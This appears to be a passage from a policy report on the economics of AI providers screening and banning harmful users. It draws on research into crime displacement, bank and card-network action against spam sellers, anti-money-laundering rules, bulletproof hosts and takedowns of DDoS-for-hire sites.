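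Shared information matters because the 67% in the example depends on the five tests being independent. If all the providers used one test, an applicant who failed it once would fail it everywhere, and only 20% would get in. Real AI providers are somewhere in between, since someone who types out his plans openly will probably fail every check. Shaffer calculated that with 20 banks whose independent tests are each 90% accurate, a bad borrower who keeps applying has an 88% chance of getting a loan. A single common test that was right only 53% of the time would give the same loss rate. That test would also refuse 47% of good borrowers, so it isn't a good model, but the comparison shows how little a good test achieves if people can retake it 20 times. A later section covers providers' attempts to share what they know.

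Loan applicants also give up. Shaffer points out that every application takes time and often requires a fee, and that some loans are worth less after a delay. If harmful users stop after two attempts, 36% get in instead of 67%. Slowing a second or third attempt therefore helps, even if the test gets no better.

A banned user who can return under a new name may not need another provider. In the previous section's example, a new email address and phone number cost $20, and Service A's better model was worth $300 more to the fraudster than Service B's. If one account in five lasts long enough for him to finish, he can expect four bans first, which cost him $80, so he stays at A. He leaves only when he expects more than about 15 bans, which happens when fewer than one account in 16 lasts. A provider that can link his new accounts to the old ones, through his device or payment card, can get below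 that rate much sooner than one that judges each account separately.

### Visible and hidden protection

A provider pays for its own monitoring, but much of the benefit, or the damage, falls on other people. Shavell (1991), in *Individual Precautions to Prevent Theft*, studied the same problem for households. A householder who spends *x* on protection loses *s(x)* if a thief gets in, which happens with probability *p*, and tries to minimise

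*p × s(x) + x*

Any protection can reduce *s*, the amount a thief takes. Visible protection, such as iron bars on a window, also reduces the household's *p* by sending thieves to another house. Shavell calls this the diversion effect. If every household adds protection at once, thieves have no easier house to go to, but theft pays less everywhere, so they attempt less of it, which is the deterrence effect. A householder acting alone ignores deterrence because one house makes almost no difference to what thieves earn.

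Private and common interests can conflict. In an invented example, a household has a 10% chance each year of losing $1,000 to a burglar, an expected loss of $100. Iron bars cost $60 a year and cut its own chance to 2%, which lowers its expected loss by $80, so it buys them. Once every house has bars, none looks easier to rob than the rest, and each household's chance settles at, say, 7%, so each spends $60 a year to lower its expected loss by only $30.

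A hidden safe creates the opposite problem. It also costs $60 a year, and it halves what a burglar can take. If burglars come as often as before, a safe saves a household only $50, so nobody buys one. But if every house had a safe and the chance of burglary fell to 7%, each household would expect to lose $35 instead of $100, saving $65 for the $60 it spent. Shavell proves that households always buy less hidden protection than would be best for them as a group, though they may buy too much or too little visible protection.

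Announced monitoring of AI users works like visible window bars on a house. A provider that advertises phone checks and staff review will lose some harmful users to its rivals, and its own record improves whether or not those users do any less harm. Unannounced monitoring works more like a hidden safe. If fraudsters know that some providers trace accounts and report them to the police, but not which ones, they have to be careful everywhere. The provider that does the tracing pays the whole cost and shares the benefit with all its competitors. The comparison with burglary is imperfect, because a householder is the victim of the theft and an AI provider usually isn't the victim of the fraud. If anything, that makes the provider care less about where the fraudster goes next.

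Two studies of the same car tracker show how much visibility can matter. Lojack is a radio transmitter hidden inside a car that police in the United States switch on after the car is stolen. Nothing on the outside shows which cars have one, so thieves can't avoid it by choosing a different car. Ayres and Levitt (1998), in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, found that car theft fell sharply where Lojack became available, while other crime hardly changed. They estimated that in high-crime areas, the benefit to society of an extra transmitter was fifteen times its social cost.

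According to NBER's *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997), a summary of an earlier version of the study, every three transmitters in a central city prevented about one car theft a year. The transmitters also led Los Angeles police to 53 workshops breaking up stolen cars for parts. Lojack buyers and their insurers received less than 10% of the total benefit, and as a result far fewer people bought it than would have been best for everyone. An AI provider that quietly traces a fraud ring and hands the evidence to the police is in much the same position as those buyers.

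In Mexico, Ford fitted Lojack to certain models in four states and advertised the fact, so thieves knew which cars to avoid. Gonzalez-Navarro (2013), in *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*, used insurers' records of individual thefts from 1999 to 2004 and found that the risk of theft for protected cars fell by 48%, or about 119 thefts a year. Thefts of the same models in other states rose by about 22 a year, so displacement offset roughly 18% of the reduction. Visible protection still prevented far more thefts than it displaced, but it harmed some other owners, whereas hidden protection had helped them. Gonzalez-Navarro found no clear sign that thieves had switched to other models, probably because many wanted parts for particular cars.

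Unpredictable checks can have a similar advantage to hidden ones. In *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources*, Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues (2019) tested roadside checkpoints for drunk drivers with police in Rajasthan, India. Some stations kept their checkpoint at the best location, and others rotated it among three. Rotating checkpoints reduced night-time accidents by 17% and deaths by 25%. Fixed checkpoints had no significant effect, because drivers learned where they were.

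AI providers can't hide everything, since customers expect to know how long a company keeps their text. But a provider can publish its retention period without revealing what its software looks for, and it can change the checks often. Hidden checks deter harmful users only if those users believe that someone is checking. In Shavell's model, thieves can't see a particular safe, but they know from experience how well protected houses are on average. Publicity about arrests, without details of how a provider found the culprits, might give harmful users a similar sense of how closely providers monitor in general.

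### When the weakest provider sets the level of protection

Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* distinguishes three ways in which separate efforts can produce shared protection. Protection may depend on the total effort, the smallest effort (the "weakest link"), or the largest (the "best shot"). People tend to do too little if they can rely on the work of others.

All of these can occur in AI. If harmful users pick a provider at random and give up once they lose their account, every provider's effort counts, as in the total-effort case. If they know which provider is laxest and its model is good enough, only that provider's effort matters. In that case, raising detection from 30% to 60% at a strict service protects nobody, but raising it from 2% to 10% at the lax one protects some people. An investigation that puts a fraud ring in prison is closer to a best shot, because it protects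 the customers of every bank, however little the other providers did.

When rejected users can apply elsewhere, the laxest provider can strongly affect how many harmful users get in, even if those users know nothing about the providers. In the example with five providers, each admitted 20% of harmful applicants and 67% got in somewhere. If four of them instead admit 5% and the fifth admits 80%, the average is still 20%, but 84% get in somewhere. That figure falls only to 83% if one of the strict providers admits none, but to 35% if the lax provider cuts its rate to 20%.

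It is less clear whether strictness at one provider makes the others stricter. In Koo and Png's model (*Private Security*, 1994), when one potential victim spends more on visible security, the others also spend more because criminals become more likely to target them. Albertazzi, Bottero and Sene describe the same process among banks in a downturn, when each bank tightens its standards further to avoid applicants the others have refused. But *Screening, Bidding, and the Loan Market Tightness* shows that more competitors can also make each bank less likely to screen. AI providers also differ from the banks and potential victims in all these models, because they usually don't lose money when a harmful user arrives.

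### What pushes a provider towards strictness or laxity

Liability and bad publicity can both penalize a provider for serving harmful customers. But courts and journalists look at the service the criminal used, so a provider that sends him to a competitor escapes blame just as well as one that stops him.

Companies that buy AI services have reasons to want both more and less monitoring. A bank, for example, wants the provider to notice if a thief is using its stolen password, but it doesn't want strangers reading its files. The logging exemptions and privacy-preserving checks that Anthropic and OpenAI introduced in 2026 suggest that competition for business customers can produce better monitoring technology as well as less monitoring.

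Partners can be more demanding than customers. A reseller needs access to other companies' models, and nearly every provider needs a cloud company and a way to take card payments. Any of these partners could threaten to cut the provider off. A partner that supplies many providers also gains less from moving a criminal from one to another, since he may still be its problem.

Monitoring also costs money. If software flags 5,000 of a provider's million accounts each month and a reviewer needs 15 minutes for each, the provider needs about eight full-time reviewers. If 1,000 of the million accounts are harmful and the software catches 600 of them, the other 4,400 flagged accounts belong to honest people, and the provider loses some of them as customers if its reviewers make mistakes. Building and updating the software costs a small company nearly as much as a large one.

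Providers that want to grow have another reason to be lax. Each question on a sign-up form drives away some honest customers, and a new company can offer privacy even if it doesn't have the best model. A new company also has little reputation to protect. If Shaffer's results for banks also hold for AI providers, those with the least reason to screen will receive the most users banned elsewhere.

### How much crime moves when someone blocks it?

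This theory doesn't predict how many harmful users actually move. Criminologists have measured displacement for street crime and burglary, and they usually find less of it than people expect. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of measures such as better locks, lighting and cameras. The evaluations contained 574 separate checks for displacement or its opposite, diffusion of benefits, in which crime also falls in places the measures didn't cover. About a quarter of the checks showed signs of displacement, and about another quarter showed diffusion. When crime did move, the increase elsewhere was on average smaller than the original reduction.

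Those fractions count checks rather than crimes and are only a rough guide. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*, two reviewers recorded whether each result was "consistent with" displacement or diffusion, which is a fairly weak standard. Still, *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits*, a review of 43 studies of larger areas, also concluded that displacement was uncommon. After a terrorist attack on the main Jewish centre in Buenos Aires in July 1994, police guarded every Jewish institution in the city around the clock. Di Tella and Schargrodsky (2004) found that car thefts fell steeply where the guards stood, with no appreciable change outside that narrow area. But thieves who scattered across a large city would be hard to detect in such data.

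A much larger experiment gave a less comforting result. In 2016, Bogotá let researchers randomly choose which of 1,919 stretches of street would get extra policing or city services for eight months. Blattman, Green and colleagues (2019) report in *Place-based interventions at scale* that police increased their time on 756 of them from 92 minutes a day to 169, and that the city targeted 201 for services such as lighting and clean-up. The researchers also tracked crime on 77,848 other stretches within 250 metres.

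The two programmes prevented an estimated 100 or so reported crimes on the treated streets. Over the whole city, the best estimate was an increase of about 800 crimes, or 2%, because small rises on thousands of nearby streets added up. Both estimates are uncertain and consistent with no effect, but the published version, Blattman, Green and colleagues (2021), rules out a total reduction of more than 2%. Earlier studies could easily have missed such small rises, since the typical one had fewer than 30 high-crime spots in each group and some looked only a block or two away.

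In Bogotá, property crime rose by an estimated 990 cases, while violent crime fell by an estimated 177. The fall in violence was not statistically significant, but the difference between the two changes was. Blattman and colleagues suggest that a thief who planned a theft will commit it on another street, while a man in a rage who meets a police officer may give up the idea for good. Most fraud with AI is planned, so the property figures are the better guide to it. Someone who asks a chatbot in a moment of anger how to hurt a person may be more like the man in a rage, and a refusal or a ban could stop him permanently.

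Displacement of street crime is usually partial because moving takes effort and adds risk. A burglar who goes to a new district has to learn which houses are empty and how to get away, and he may stand out there. Good opportunities are also concentrated in a few places. Another target may be a poor substitute, as it was for the Mexican thieves who needed particular parts.

Much of that difficulty disappears online. The fraudster can sign up with another AI provider in minutes and paste in the same prompts. He also keeps the same victims. When a burglar moves, the people on his old street are safer, but when the fraudster switches providers, the small bank's customers still receive his emails. In Koo and Png's model, security is more likely to divert criminals than to deter them if the prize is large or if other victims are easy to find. For an AI user, the equivalent of another victim is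 another provider, which he can find with one web search.

He may still lose something by moving, especially if the new model is worse. The share of the benefit that survives is

*1 − (share of harmful users who move × harm each does at the new service, relative to the old)*

counting only those who leave or stop because of the monitoring. If 18% move and do as much harm as before, as with the Mexican car thieves, 82% of the benefit survives. If 80% move, which is plausible for people who can switch in minutes, only 20% survives. But if the same 80% can do just half as much harm with the model they move to, 60% does.

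## What happened when banks and card networks screened their customers?

People who sell fake medicines online can replace a blocked website in minutes, much as a fraudster can replace an AI account. But they need a bank to take card payments from their customers, and few banks will. In 2011 and 2012, brand owners and card networks got banks to close many of these sellers' accounts, and researchers recorded where the sellers went next.

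### Who answers for a dishonest shop

Suppose a customer pays $100 for pills with a Visa card. The website sends the card number to its bank, the *acquiring bank*, which uses Visa's network to ask the customer's bank to approve the payment. If the customer's bank agrees, it sets the money aside and sends it to the acquiring bank about a day later.

Customers can dispute a payment many months after making it. If the shop has disappeared by then, the acquiring bank has to cover the refund, as McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) explain in *Priceless*. Banks therefore charge risky shops 10% or more of each sale, compared with under 2% for some ordinary ones. They also commonly hold back a tenth of a risky shop's takings for 90 to 180 days. Unlike most AI providers, an acquiring bank pays for some of the damage its customers do, so it has a reason to ask who they are.

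Card networks give an acquiring bank another reason to screen its merchants. They can fine a bank whose merchants break the rules, increase the fine with each round of violations, and eventually bar it from offering merchant accounts. In June 2011 Visa classed online pharmacies as high-risk, raised its fines, and required banks to have $100 million in equity capital before signing up new high-risk online merchants. Mastercard's *Security Rules and Procedures Merchant Edition* (2025) also requires banks to screen new merchants and monitor existing ones, and sets charges for those that don't comply. Since July 2026 banks have also had to investigate suspected scams on Mastercard's network within 72 hours, according to the payments company Corepay, in *Mastercard's New Scam Merchant Rules in 2026*.

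When a bank expels a merchant for a serious breach, it adds the business to MATCH, a list that Mastercard runs and other banks have to use. An entry lasts five years. According to The Green Sheet, a payments trade magazine, a merchant can normally get off the list early only by fixing a failure in card-data security or showing that the bank added it in error. Because other banks can see the entry, it is harder for an expelled merchant to try one bank after another than for a banned AI user to try other providers.

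Because the list identifies businesses, a seller can get around it by applying again through a new one. McCoy and colleagues describe criminal middlemen who register a series of shell companies and run other people's sales through them. The list can also hurt honest merchants. The Green Sheet reports that one bank listed a merchant for fraud during a public controversy, then withdrew the entry after admitting that it had closed the account only to protect its own reputation.

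### Three banks for nearly all the spam

In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) looked for the stage of the spam business where sellers had the fewest alternatives. They collected nearly a billion web addresses from junk email between August and October 2010 and traced them to sites selling medicines, replica luxury goods and pirated software. They then bought products from the sites and learned from their card issuer which acquiring banks received the money.

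The 76 purchases the researchers could trace went through 13 acquiring banks. Three of the banks handled payments for the sites advertised in over 95% of the spam. One of the three, Azerigazbank in Azerbaijan, handled payments for the sites in more than 60%.

A *chokepoint* is a stage of supply with so few suppliers that anyone they refuse has little choice, so one supplier's large share isn't enough to create one. A single Russian company had registered almost 40% of the web addresses, but a seller could get a new address for under a dollar from any of hundreds of other companies. A new merchant account took days or weeks to arrange, and the researchers found no middleman who would provide one in less than five days. Over another four months of buying, they saw many sellers change banks, but only one bank appeared that they had not already seen.

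The money a bank holds back makes switching banks even more expensive. Suppose a seller takes in $1 million a month and his bank holds back 10% for six months. After the first six months, the bank always has $600,000 of his money, which he may lose if it closes his account over a complaint. By comparison, a ban cost the fraudster in the previous section's AI example $20.

### What the sellers did when their accounts closed

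McCoy and colleagues tested whether closing accounts worked. Over about two years, they placed 676 orders with 40 sales programmes for medicines and pirated software, and 429 of the orders succeeded. These programmes supply the goods, process the payments and pay a commission to the spammers who bring in customers, so a programme without a bank can't take payments or pay its spammers.

During the study, brand owners started making test purchases of their own and reporting the results to the card networks. The network then identified the acquiring bank and told it to act or face a fine. The researchers obtained details of about 170 such complaints. In all but a few cases, the account stopped taking payments within 30 days.

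The table shows what happened to the researchers' next purchase from a programme after one of its accounts stopped being used, with and without a complaint.

| Next purchase | Medicines, no complaint (141 accounts) | Medicines, complaint (32) | Software, no complaint (44) | Software, complaint (16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 35% | 9% | 41% | 13% |
| Went through a different bank | 47% | 78% | 41% | 50% |
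| No further purchase succeeded | 18% | 13% | 18% | 38% |

Complaints about medicine sellers mostly led them to switch banks. Purchases failed no more often after a complaint than after an account closed for other reasons. Switching still meant lost sales and forfeited money, which in many cases could exceed $1 million. One seller complained on a forum that Visa was "burning us with napalm".

Software sellers did worse. Failures were twice as common after a complaint. That figure rests on only 16 accounts, but the sellers' own messages support it. In late November 2011, a programme called OEMPay told its spammers that its bank had stopped working and that it would close while it looked for another. One forum member wrote that the trade was coming to an end, and a week later reported that all the software programmes had closed. But at least two survived by dropping the complaining company's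 products, since only a brand's owner could complain about it.

McCoy and colleagues attribute the difference to how thoroughly the brand owners complained. One large software maker complained about every programme, then about each new account a programme opened. A bank that took on any of these programmes could expect trouble within weeks, so even banks that specialised in risky customers had no reason to accept them. The complaints about medicines covered only some of the sellers, and that trade was larger and more profitable.

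Sellers also tried to hide what they were selling. Every card payment includes a code for the type of business, and in 2010 about 90% of the medicine sales were coded correctly. After Visa singled out pharmacies, sellers increasingly posed as grocers or cosmetics shops, and by the last two months of the study about 70% of the codes were false. One software seller ran its payments through a Spanish car rental agency. These arrangements broke the networks' rules whatever the goods were, so many banks closed them as soon as they found out, without waiting for a brand owner to complain.

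To keep out test buyers, some medicine sellers started screening their customers. One programme asked new buyers for photo ID, and a spammer who worked for it reported that only about 10% of his orders then went through. Other sellers tried to do without cards, using money transfers, cash on delivery, PayPal and Bitcoin. By all accounts, these alternatives failed for the software sellers, because ordinary shoppers were used to paying by card and could buy elsewhere if a site wouldn't take one. *Active Data Collection Techniques to Understand Online Scammers and Cybercriminals* (Park, 2016) found that action against payments also constrained sellers of DDoS attacks, which knock websites offline by flooding them with traffic.

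### Where drug money went when banks looked harder

A drug trafficker with cash to hide has more options than a pill seller, because he doesn't need strangers to be able to pay him and can use any bank, business or country that will take the money. If strict monitoring only moves harmful customers elsewhere, we should see that in money laundering.

In July 2008, Colombia ordered its banks to set up systems for detecting money laundering. Slutzky, Villamizar-Villegas and Williams, in *Drug Money and Bank Lending*, compared towns where police had seized a lot of cocaine in earlier years with towns where they had seized little or none. Nothing changed at first, because each bank had to design its own system. Then in early 2010, the number of laundering cases reaching prosecutors more than doubled, and deposits began to grow more slowly in the towns with large past seizures than in the others.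 Annual deposit growth was 1.2 percentage points lower for each standard deviation increase in past seizures, compared with average growth of 9.5% before the policy.

This comparison alone can't show whether money left the banks or moved to a quieter town, since either would widen the gap. Slutzky and colleagues therefore looked at Colombians' holdings in Switzerland, Luxembourg, Jersey, Guernsey and the Isle of Man, which they classed as attractive to launderers. If traffickers had only moved their money to other towns, they would presumably have kept sending money abroad as before. Instead, holdings in those places fell by about a third relative to holdings in safer countries.

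The test is indirect, and it would miss money that left the banking system. Slutzky and colleagues mention illegal gold mining as one possible destination. Colombia's comptroller found that 63% of the mining sector was operating illegally in 2011, up from 36% a decade earlier. The timing is consistent with money moving into illegal mining, but the increase covers ten years and could have other causes.

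Borrowers with no part in the drug trade were also harmed. Banks that had relied on deposits from cocaine towns lent less elsewhere. Small firms that were one standard deviation more dependent on these banks had a 9.3% larger fall in sales.

In the United States, regulators became much stricter in 2012. HSBC agreed to pay $1.9 billion over money laundering, and First Bank of Delaware lost its charter. *The Weight of Compliance* (Ağca, Slutzky and Zeume, 2026) compared counties the government had designated as centres of drug trafficking with other counties between 2010 and 2016. It also separated the largest 1% of banks, those with at least 100 branches, from the rest.

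In the drug-trafficking counties, smaller banks cut their branches by roughly 3% relative to other counties, and their deposits fell too. Large banks expanded, so the total number of branches hardly changed and total deposits rose by about 2%. Ağca and colleagues favour the explanation that anti-laundering checks cost small banks more relative to their size. Much of the work is the same whatever the bank's size, and one industry survey put spending on the checks at 0.83% of assets for small banks and 0.08% for large ones.

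Business moved towards large banks with big compliance departments, which is the reverse of what the simple theory of adverse selection would suggest. This happened because the authorities had raised the cost of being lax for every bank at once. But Ağca and colleagues measured all deposits, and dirty money may have moved differently from the rest. The drug-trafficking counties' share of banks' reports of suspicious activity rose from 74% in 2012 to 80% in each of the next two years. The researchers could not tell whether large banks were catching more launderers, filing reports to protect themselves, or serving more criminals because they thought themselves too important to prosecute.

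Ağca and colleagues also checked some other places where the money might have gone. Businesses that handle a lot of cash, such as bars and restaurants, shrank in the drug-trafficking counties, so launderers don't seem to have moved there in large numbers. House prices are harder to interpret. Median asking prices in the drug-trafficking counties rose by 5% relative to other counties, at a time when companies handling all-cash purchases didn't have to record the real buyer. The increase was larger in poorer neighbourhoods, which the researchers think is better explained by easier access to credit than by criminals buying property.

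The long-term results look poor. University of Maryland's *Banks' Efforts to Curb Money Laundering Fail Abysmally, Says UMD Criminologist* describes a study co-led by criminologist Peter Reuter, which found no evidence that laundering had declined since the international system of controls began in 1989, even though bank checks had become more sophisticated, expensive and intrusive. Laundering is very hard to measure (a common estimate is 2 to 5% of world GDP), so a moderate decline could have gone unnoticed. Still, the Colombian and American studies cover particular places, and money that leaves one place can move to another.

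### Refusing whole groups of customers

Fines can also make a bank too strict. Suppose a bank earns $2,000 a year from a small company that sends migrants' wages abroad, but monitoring the account properly costs $5,000. The bank will close the account even if it is sure the company is honest. Dropping a whole class of customers in this way, instead of judging each one, is called *de-risking*. According to US government auditors cited by Ağca and colleagues, many banks said they scaled back along the border with Mexico partly because of the fines and tougher enforcement.

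Anti-money laundering policies can harm people far removed from the crime, and *Unintended Consequences of Anti–Money Laundering Policies for Poor Countries* warns that those in poor countries may be particularly affected. *Turned Down for What?*, an article on access to finance, notes that business owners cite complex procedures as a main reason for not applying for financial products, while criminal groups often have ample resources for laundering. Extra paperwork then fails the single-crossing condition from earlier in this report, because it deters a market trader with no accountant more than it deters a well-funded cartel.

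De-risking can also make harmful customers harder to find. The wage-transfer company may turn to a less careful bank or to couriers carrying cash. Its honest customers would then be using the same channels as people avoiding scrutiny, so using those channels would be weaker evidence of guilt.

### Cryptocurrency exchanges and mixers

Identity checks have varied more among cryptocurrency exchanges, which swap digital coins for ordinary money, than among banks. Some exchanges ask for a passport and a photograph, while others have let customers trade with little more than an email address. A *mixer* makes coins harder to trace by pooling them from many users and paying them out again.

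Garantex, an exchange that operated mainly from Russia, shows how customers can move together. The US Treasury imposed sanctions on it in April 2022, but it kept trading until March 2025, when American, German and Finnish authorities seized its websites and servers. In August 2025 the Treasury imposed sanctions on another exchange, Grinex. The Treasury said that Garantex's staff had created Grinex and moved their customers' deposits there, so those customers didn't have to look for a new exchange.

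The mixer Tornado Cash was harder to close because its core is a program that runs on the Ethereum network without an operator. The Treasury sanctioned it in August 2022. In November 2024 an appeals court ruled that the Treasury had exceeded its powers, and the Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025. Law-abiding exchanges could refuse coins that had come through the mixer, but no company could stop people from using the program itself. Similarly, no company can turn users away from an open-weight AI model that runs on their own computers.

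Cryptocurrency also suits some crimes better than others. A gang that has locked a hospital's files can demand payment in it, whereas the software sellers who tried Bitcoin in 2012 needed shoppers to choose it. The gang still has to turn the coins into money it can spend, and an exchange that checks identities may catch it then, unless the gang finds an exchange that doesn't.

### How far AI services resemble card payments

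Payment screening worked best where every alternative was bad. Whether a harmful AI user has good alternatives depends on the task. If he needs the most capable models, he has only a few developers to choose from, perhaps no more than the number of banks that served spammers. For a simpler task, such as writing a fraudulent email, he can use open-weight models from many hosts or run one himself.

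No organisation has the power over AI providers that Visa and Mastercard have over banks. Developers, cloud companies and the card networks themselves can threaten to cut off a lax provider, but none of them can recall a model that people have downloaded. The card networks would need a rule on what counts as too little monitoring, and a way to detect it. A brand owner could identify a pill seller's bank by buying something on the seller's website for a few tens of dollars, but someone who receives a fraudulent email usually can't tell which model wrote it, let alone which company ran the model.

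A pill seller also needs new payments from strangers every day, so losing his bank stops his income at once. Some harmful users of AI similarly depend on continued access, such as a gang that uses a model all day to write to its victims. Others need an account for only one evening, so banning them the next morning is too late to stop them.

AI providers could fairly easily copy the payment system's practice of holding back money. Suppose a provider asked each new customer for a $500 deposit and kept the deposits of those it banned for misuse. An honest user with a one in 1,000 chance of a mistaken ban would expect to lose 50 cents, and would have the inconvenience of tying up the money. The fraudster in the earlier example, who expected four bans before finishing a job worth $1,000, would expect to lose $2,000 in deposits and would give up on that provider. He could still make just under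 $700 at Service B, unless it asked for a deposit too.

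## What happened when web hosts and domain sellers removed abusive customers?

A pill seller who has found a bank still needs a website, which depends on several other companies. A *host* rents out the computer that stores the site and connects it to the internet. A *registrar* sells the domain name, such as example.com. A site with enemies also needs a company to filter out DDoS attacks, which flood a site with traffic. *Bad Gateway*, by the ADL, an American group that campaigns against extremism, reports that a site's content disappears when its host drops it, while losing DDoS protection leaves the site open to attack.

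Most hosts remove a customer after enough complaints. A *bulletproof* host knowingly lets its customers break the law and helps them stay online when people complain. It closely resembles an AI service that advertises weak monitoring. Someone who loses a host or a domain name can often replace it within a day or two, so this market is a harder test of strictness than card payments were.

### Two companies disconnect McColo

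In 2008 McColo, a hosting company in California, had customers who ran *botnets*, networks of hijacked computers that send spam on command. It also hosted fake pharmacies and child abuse images, and complaints to the company achieved nothing. The Washington Post then showed its evidence to Global Crossing and Hurricane Electric, the two companies that connected McColo to the internet. Both disconnected McColo on 11 November, and the controllers of six major botnets lost contact with the hijacked computers.

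The botnets controlled from McColo had been sending more than 75% of the world's spam, according to Martin (2009), in *Spam levels recover*. Estimates of how far spam fell after McColo was shut down commonly ranged from 35 to 50%, though one security company put the fall at 80% (ITPro, *Worldwide spam spewing server taken down*). Clayton (2009), in *How much did shutting down McColo help?*, confirmed a clear drop at a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers, but also found that blacklists of known senders caught a smaller share of the remaining spam. Much of the spam that stopped was therefore the kind that simple filters already blocked, so people may have noticed less difference in their inboxes than the totals suggest.

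The computers were still hijacked and only needed new instructions to send spam again. On 15 November McColo found a reseller that connected it through another network, Telia. Spamhaus, which tracks spammers, saw the botnets resume sending spam in the few hours before Telia cancelled the connection. Spam began to rise again two weeks after the original disconnection, and Martin reports that it took four months to return to its old level.

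By a rough calculation, the disconnection prevented about six and a half weeks' worth of spam, if volume fell by two thirds, stayed there for two weeks and then climbed steadily back over three and a half months. If volume fell by only 40%, it prevented about four weeks' worth. The spammers also learned from the experience, and Google's researchers thought they were either building sturdier botnets that sent less or running existing ones below capacity to attract less attention.

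### Spammers change domain names

Each domain ending, such as .com or .cn, has a single registry that sets rules for the registrars selling names under it. For much of 2007 and 2008, a name under China's .cn cost one yuan, or about 15 US cents, and required few documents. Spammers used these names and discarded them once they were blacklisted. On 14 December 2009, the Chinese registry began requiring paper documents and restricting registrations by individuals, and the lowest price rose to about $10.

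In *On the Effects of Registrar-level Intervention*, Liu, Levchenko and colleagues tracked the domain names that appeared in spam before and after the change. Spammers stopped registering .cn names almost at once, though much of the fall came shortly before the announcement, so some of them may have had advance warning. From mid-January they were registering names under Russia's .ru domain about as fast as they had registered .cn ones. They took six weeks to use up the .cn names they already had, then switched to .ru within a week. The total volume of spam did not change. Like Service A in the earlier example, the Chinese registry had cleaned up its own business, but here the people who left did as much harm as before.

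A second case went somewhat better. In September 2010 eNom, one of the largest registrars, agreed to act on reports from LegitScript, a company that checks online pharmacies. eNom disabled names that sellers were already using, rather than making new names harder to buy. Liu and colleagues had a list of 1,223 .com names at eNom that spammers had used to advertise pharmacies. By late January 2011 eNom had frozen 67% of them, and another 12% had moved to other registrars. Most of the names that moved belonged to one sales programme, which transferred 100 names to the same registrar over three days in October.

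The frozen names were a real loss to the sellers, especially when the names ranked well in search results. But only 9% of the 14,286 pharmacy names in the whole sample were registered through eNom. Most names were also worth little more than their price. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier study of one botnet in which spammers used each name for less than six days on average, so a registrar that took a week to respond would hardly have disrupted them. Liu and colleagues concluded that action by one registrar or registry was unlikely to work, and that stricter rules, such as requiring photo ID, would have to apply worldwide.

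### The accounts of a bulletproof host

In May 2018 Dutch and Thai police closed MaxiDed, a large bulletproof host, and seized seven years of its business records. Noroozian, Koenders and colleagues (2019) used those records in *Platforms in Everything* to work out who MaxiDed's customers were, what they paid and how much the company earned.

MaxiDed had no network of its own. Its website listed servers that MaxiDed or one of 14 outside merchants could rent from ordinary hosting companies. MaxiDed took 20% of each merchant's sale. The listings specified what a customer was allowed to do, such as sharing pirated films, running a fake pharmacy or faking the source of internet traffic, which is useful in DDoS attacks. In private chats, staff also agreed to activities they preferred not to advertise, such as controlling a botnet.

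About a quarter of MaxiDed's listings openly allowed abuse, but they attracted two thirds of its server orders. Two thirds of its 6,782 paying customers bought at least one of these servers. Some of the other customers were honest, but some broke the rules on cheaper servers. This annoyed the staff, who thought those customers should have bought the more expensive servers that allowed abuse. MaxiDed had a far larger share of harmful users than the lax Service B in the earlier example, where the share was below 1%. This was presumably because MaxiDed advertised its tolerance and offered honest customers little they couldn't get elsewhere.

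Customers paid surprisingly little for this tolerance. The median price of a virtual server, which is a share of a larger machine, was $35 a month if the listing allowed abuse and $25 if it didn't. For a whole machine, the prices were $146 and $95. Only the riskiest uses cost much more, at a median of $174 compared with $50 for all servers that didn't allow abuse. Noroozian and colleagues attribute the low prices partly to competition, since four in five listings that allowed abuse never found a buyer.

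MaxiDed's customers also paid in advance and got no refund if the ordinary host that owned the server shut it down. In the riskiest category this happened to 19% of servers, and customers typically lost six days' use. At $174 a month, that is about $34 per closure, or $6.50 averaged over all rentals. Customers kept the loss small by renting for about a month at a time, whereas people who rented ordinary servers typically paid for three. A loss this small, like the $20 cost of replacing a banned AI account, is unlikely to deter anyone.

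MaxiDed itself made little money. It took in $3.4 million over the seven years and had $280,000 left after paying merchants and hosts, before any spending on staff or offices. A 9% rise in those payments would have wiped that out. Noroozian and colleagues therefore think higher costs could put such hosts out of business. However, MaxiDed's owners kept it running at a loss in 2017 and 2018. They also ran DepFile, a file-sharing service that was a major source of child abuse material, on servers they obtained through MaxiDed without paying the bills. DepFile made a $4.4 million profit, so MaxiDed may have been worth keeping despite its losses.

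### Closing attack-for-hire sites

Customers of attack-for-hire sites pay $10 to $20 a month to launch DDoS attacks, which they can do without any technical skill. Many are teenagers who want to knock an opponent out of an online game. The police have repeatedly closed groups of these sites. Researchers can count attacks before and after the closures using decoy servers that attackers try to exploit and the running totals that many sites publish to impress customers.

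The results for the first three actions in the table come from *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues), and those for the last two come from *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025). The final column is the fall multiplied by its duration.

| Action | Fall in attacks | Duration | Attacks prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| HackForums, a hacking forum, bans advertisements for attack services, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks | About 4 weeks' worth |
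| Police close the site Webstresser, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks | Under 1 week's worth |
| FBI seizes 15 domain names and announces three arrests, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks | About 3 weeks' worth |
| Police in several countries seize the names of 48 services, December 2022 | 20–40% | At most 6 weeks | 1 to 2 weeks' worth |
| Police seize the names of 11 services, May 2023 | No clear fall | None | None measurable |

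Even these modest figures may be too high for the December actions, since attacks often dip around Christmas. Collier and colleagues adjusted for the season, but Vu and colleagues warn that their estimate for 2022 is an upper limit because it may include some of the usual holiday decline. In *DDoS Hide & Seek*, Kopp, Santanna and colleagues (2019) studied the 2018 seizures using traffic data from internet networks and also found only a temporary reduction.

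Of the 48 services in the 2022 action, 23 never returned. A few of their operators tried to sell their software or looked for freelance programming work, and one wrote that the income was too risky. The other 25 came back, half of them within 19 hours, usually under almost the same name. The following May, police seized 11 services, including nine of those 25, and this time all 11 returned. The first round had removed the less committed operators, so the second mostly hit people who had already rebuilt once.

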